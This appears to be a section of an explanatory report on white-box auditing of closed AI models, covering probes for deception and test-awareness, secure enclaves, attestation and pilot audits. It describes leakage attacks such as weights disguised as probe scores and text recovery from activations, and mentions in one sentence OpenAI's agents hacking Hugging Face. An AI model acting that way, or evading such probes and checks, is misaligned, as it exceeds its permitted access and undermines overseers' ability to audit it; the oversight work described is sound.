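Suppose a developer agreed to let an outside auditor read the activations of a closed model. The developer's engineers would need a specification of which texts to run, which layers to read and what may leave the server. In this example, the auditor wants to run three probes, for deception, awareness of being tested and harmful intent, at ten layers on 100,000 transcripts of 4,000 tokens each. The model has the same width as Kimi K2 Thinking, 7,168, and each activation value takes two bytes.

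### The request in numbers

The transcripts contain 400 million tokens. At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second on an eight-GPU node, the run would take about eight hours and cost $190 at the H100 rental price used earlier. Both figures are lower bounds, because Goodfire copied activations from one layer and the auditor wants ten. If the model first had to generate all 400 million tokens, that would take another 43 hours on a node producing 2,600 tokens per second.

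The amount of data that leaves depends on where the probes run. Each probe gives one four-byte score per token, so three probes at each of ten layers give 30 scores, or 120 bytes, per token. The last column of the table applies the 1 GB daily limit discussed for NDIF as a protection against theft of the weights.

| What leaves the server | Calculation | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
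| Raw activations | 400 million × 10 × 7,168 × 2 bytes | 57 TB | 157 years |
| Every probe score | 400 million × 30 × 4 bytes | 48 GB | 48 days |
| Each transcript's highest scores | 100,000 × 30 × 4 bytes | 12 MB | 17 minutes |

The 30 probes contain about 215,000 weights, so the auditor would send less than half a megabyte of probes and get 12 MB back.

The smallest file shows that a transcript scored high for deception, but not where in the transcript. Saving the position of each highest-scoring token would fix this and only double the file to 24 MB. As with Garçon, deciding later to measure something else means running the model again.

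### Labels, code and repeat runs

These calculations assume the auditor already has working probes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what it takes to train one. They trained small networks as probes to detect lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights, using between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5.

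The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and activations from one layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, although probes on the Mistral model kept improving. An auditor could therefore probably use fewer than ten layers, but may have to try several on a new model to find out which ones to use.

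The probes' AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and on one kind, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing. Training on more examples of the original kind often made performance on the new kinds worse. The auditor would need labelled examples of each kind of deception that matters, including some from realistic conversations.

Labeling transcripts can take far longer than the run. At 3,000 transcripts per probe, the auditor needs 9,000 for three probes, which the node could process in 43 minutes. A person takes about 12 minutes to read a 4,000-token transcript, so reading all 9,000 would take 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Even 100 per probe would take 60 hours to read.

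Goyal and colleagues used a dataset that avoids most of this reading. A reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly. But such a label applies to only one model, because a model that can't answer the question correctly could give the same wrong answer by mistake. The auditor would have to collect new replies from every model it tests.

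The developer also has to provide hooks. Goodfire could modify SGLang because that public engine already ran Kimi. A closed model runs on private code, so the developer's engineers would have to write the hooks or adapt the ones its own researchers use. They would also have to document the tokenizer, the markers that separate speakers, and the exact point in each layer where a hook reads.

No developer has published how long this takes. If two engineers needed a month, at an assumed $25,000 each, their time would cost more than 250 times as much as the GPUs.

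Some of the work recurs with each new version. Kimi K3 followed K2 Thinking within nine months, and its attention residuals change what a vector from one layer contains. The auditor would have to retrain the probes, or at least retest them, each time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of assurance for audits, and its "high assurance" level combines white-box access with an engagement of several years.

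### Four places to run the audit

The previous section described levels of access, but the same level can come with very different risks depending on who runs the model.

| Arrangement | Possible experiments | What could leak | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor gets the weights | All, including fine-tuning | The whole model | The auditor, to keep the weights safe |
| The auditor works at the developer's offices | Whatever the developer's tools and rules allow | Know-how to the auditor, test material to the developer | Both, to respect the agreed rules |
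| The developer runs a remote interface | Whatever requests the interface accepts | Activations and possibly weights to the auditor, test material to the developer | The developer, to run the right model and not train on the tests |
| Both send their material to secure hardware | Code that both sides approve | Whatever the approved results contain | The chip maker and usually the cloud provider |

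An auditor who has the weights can change the experiment at any time without asking permission. But the auditor also needs eight GPUs and the private code, and the developer can't recall a leaked copy of the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators who get weights for work such as probing and steering tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

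Auditing a model at the developer's offices avoids moving the weights, but the terms of access may still be restrictive. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Six days would be enough for the eight-hour run only if the auditor brought labelled data and the developer already had hooks.

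A remote interface lets the auditor work for longer and from anywhere, but the developer can see all the transcripts the auditor sends and could later train on them by accident.

Secure hardware is meant to solve this. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. It uses the key to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running that changes if anyone alters the software. This signed statement is called an attestation. An audit would go roughly like this:

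1. One side starts an enclave with software that both sides have inspected.
2. Each side checks the attestation against the software it expects.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted transcripts and probes. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. Both sides approve the code for the experiment. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Neither side then has to show the other its material. Trask and colleagues point out that the protection would fail if the chip maker and the cloud provider colluded, or if the chip's secrets leaked.

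Apollo Research expects that evaluations with sensitive kinds of access could take place in isolated environments.

### A fixed menu or arbitrary code

The developer also has to decide what requests to accept. Bucknall and Trager list the insertion of custom functions as a separate permission from viewing activations. Garçon ran any Python function a colleague sent, while Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues at first limited NNsight's remote requests to approved operations. The most restrictive option is a fixed menu. The auditor's whole request would fit in one menu item, which might look like this:

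```python
result = audit.run_probes(
    transcripts="set_a",
    layers=[5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41, 47, 53, 59],
    weights=probe_weights,   # 10 layers x 3 probes x 7,168
    keep="highest_per_transcript",
)
```

A fixed menu of experiments is easier to secure, but it limits the auditor to experiments the developer anticipated. If a probe gives a strange result, the auditor can't patch an activation from one transcript into another to find the cause unless the menu includes that operation.

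A dishonest auditor who can run arbitrary code could write a function that returns the model's weights disguised as scores. Kimi's weights take up about 500 GB, so a single run that returns 48 GB of false scores could leak about a tenth of the model. At 12 MB per run, stealing all the weights would take over 40,000 runs, but 12 MB could still hold confidential instructions or a few valuable code files.

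Even a menu can leak activations if the auditor chooses the probe weights. A probe with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else returns one number from the activation exactly. With 7,168 such probes and a score for every token, the auditor could rebuild every vector at a layer. The developer would have to limit both the number of different probes run on each transcript and the size of the results. With three probes per layer, the auditor learns at most three numbers about each vector.

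Trask and colleagues propose a compromise between a menu and arbitrary code. Each side shows the other most of its code but may hide parts if software in the enclave confirms that they call only functions on an agreed list. The list could include adding two matrices, for example, but not opening a network connection. This stops hidden code from sending data out directly. The reviewers still have to check that the approved result doesn't contain more than it should.

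### Recovering text from activations

An auditor may want to run probes on real users' conversations, because models sometimes behave differently in tests. The developer might prefer to send activations instead of the conversations, believing that nobody can read a list of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes this as a common privacy assumption and explains why it is unsafe. An earlier result, SIPIT, established that different texts never produce the same sequence of activations at a model's last layer, so the activations contain enough information to identify the text.

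Someone with the weights can recover the text from the activations by trial and error. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the first vector depends on the first token alone. They try every token in the vocabulary until one produces the right vector, then move on to the second token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 4,000-token transcript takes at most 400 million trials, which equals the number of tokens in the whole audit, and a better search would need fewer.

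An auditor without the weights would find this harder, but perhaps not impossible. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents four attacks, covering both white-box and black-box access. It also tests a defence that adds random noise to the activations, but the attack used in that test could still recover text with a similar meaning, even when the noise was enough to seriously damage the model's answers.

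Saving fewer vectors doesn't guarantee privacy either, since *Rep2Text* (2025) recovers information about a text from its last token's vector alone. Outputs are safer to save. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no existing method can reliably recover a prompt from a model's answer or token scores. The paper's own search method did recover 139 tokens of personal information from made-up conversations, but it needs the model's weights, and the largest model inverted had 3 billion parameters.

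The same reasoning applies to probe scores. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and the auditor's 30 scores per token contain 960 bits, so someone with the weights could probably run the same search on the 48 GB file. The file of highest scores has 120 bytes per transcript, and 4,000 tokens of English need about 2,000 bytes even with excellent compression, so it can't contain the full conversations. It can still reveal that a particular user probably asked for something harmful.

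In a secure hardware enclave, the risk falls mainly on the auditor, whose secret test prompts could leak to the developer. The developer has the weights, so it could work out the prompts if it saw the activations or the score for every token. The enclave would have to encrypt these results so that only the auditor could read them.

### Proving that the inspected model is the deployed one

A developer could connect the auditor to the wrong version of a model by mistake, or deliberately offer one with extra safety training. To check, the auditor could send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. This might catch a crude substitution but would probably miss a small change, especially since answers vary from one run to the next.

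Access to activations can help a little. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, SVIP, in which a provider returns activations along with its answers and the user checks them with specially designed tasks. SVIP is meant to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, and doesn't address other kinds of cheating.

Goyal and colleagues tested a related trick, in which a developer reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They used 1,500 tiny classifiers with five inputs each. A probe given only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at telling whether a response was genuine. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05. These gains are modest and may not carry over to language models.

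An attestation gives much stronger evidence. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that connects an audit to the model people later use:

1. An enclave loads the model, the audit code and the test data, and computes a hash of each.
2. It runs the audit and publishes an attestation that ties the result to those hashes in a public log.
3. When a user connects later, another enclave loads the model and refuses to run it if its hash doesn't match the one in the log.
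4. The user gets a signed statement with each answer, linking it to the audited model.

The fourth step requires the public service to run in enclaves too, which is a much bigger commitment than a one-off audit. If only the audit runs in an enclave, the attestation proves which weights the auditor tested but not which weights the public uses. Any change to the weights, however small, produces a new hash, so a company that updates its model every month would need a new audit each time, or a rule for which changes are too small to require one.

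Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight to fit in an enclave on ordinary CPUs. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave, and cost 48 times as much per token. Most of the slowdown came from using CPUs, because the same compressed model ran at only 2.04 tokens per second on the same number of CPU cores without an enclave.

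Compression would matter more in a white-box audit. The procedure can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two have slightly different activations, so the auditor would have to check that the probes work equally well on both.

### What the pilots have tested

Enclaves on GPUs avoid most of that slowdown. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of one by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset for AISI's confidential tests. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

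Neither organisation had secrets at stake, because the model and data were public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test with real secrets as the main step left. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced such a test in August 2026. The auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran private prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model.

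| | 2024 pilot | *Attestable Audits* prototype | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B, four-bit | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Hardware | H100 enclave | CPU enclave | One H100 in an enclave |
| Test material | 5 rows of public data | 1,500 prompts from public benchmarks | Private prompts, number not published |
| Read from the model | Outputs | Outputs | Outputs |
| Slowdown | Not measured | About 110 times, compared with a GPU | Not measured |

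Both pilots cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% overhead for a GPU enclave. If that holds for a whole node, the auditor's eight-hour run would take less than half an hour longer. At the prototype's slowdown, the same run would take more than a month.

The 2026 pilot also required AVERI to trust Google more than the full design would. Google's engineers judged it too hard to rewrite the model's private code with only public functions, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Google also supplied the cloud and the services that signed and verified the attestation. A sceptical auditor would want someone else to do at least the verification.

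The worked audit needs eight GPUs in one protected system, but the 2026 pilot used only one. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not support using several GPUs together, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of protected GPUs as their next milestone. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes running an entire large model in secure hardware as impractical because memory is limited and performance is slower.

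Trask and colleagues nevertheless say that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. The 2024 timings support this for a very small test, but it may not be true of a trillion-weight model, which no one has yet run in a protected cluster.

A test with activations could start much smaller. The 2026 set-up already ran a closed model on an auditor's secret prompts inside one enclave, and its GPU could easily run a few probes. Google would have to add a hook to its private code and agree to release one more number per prompt.
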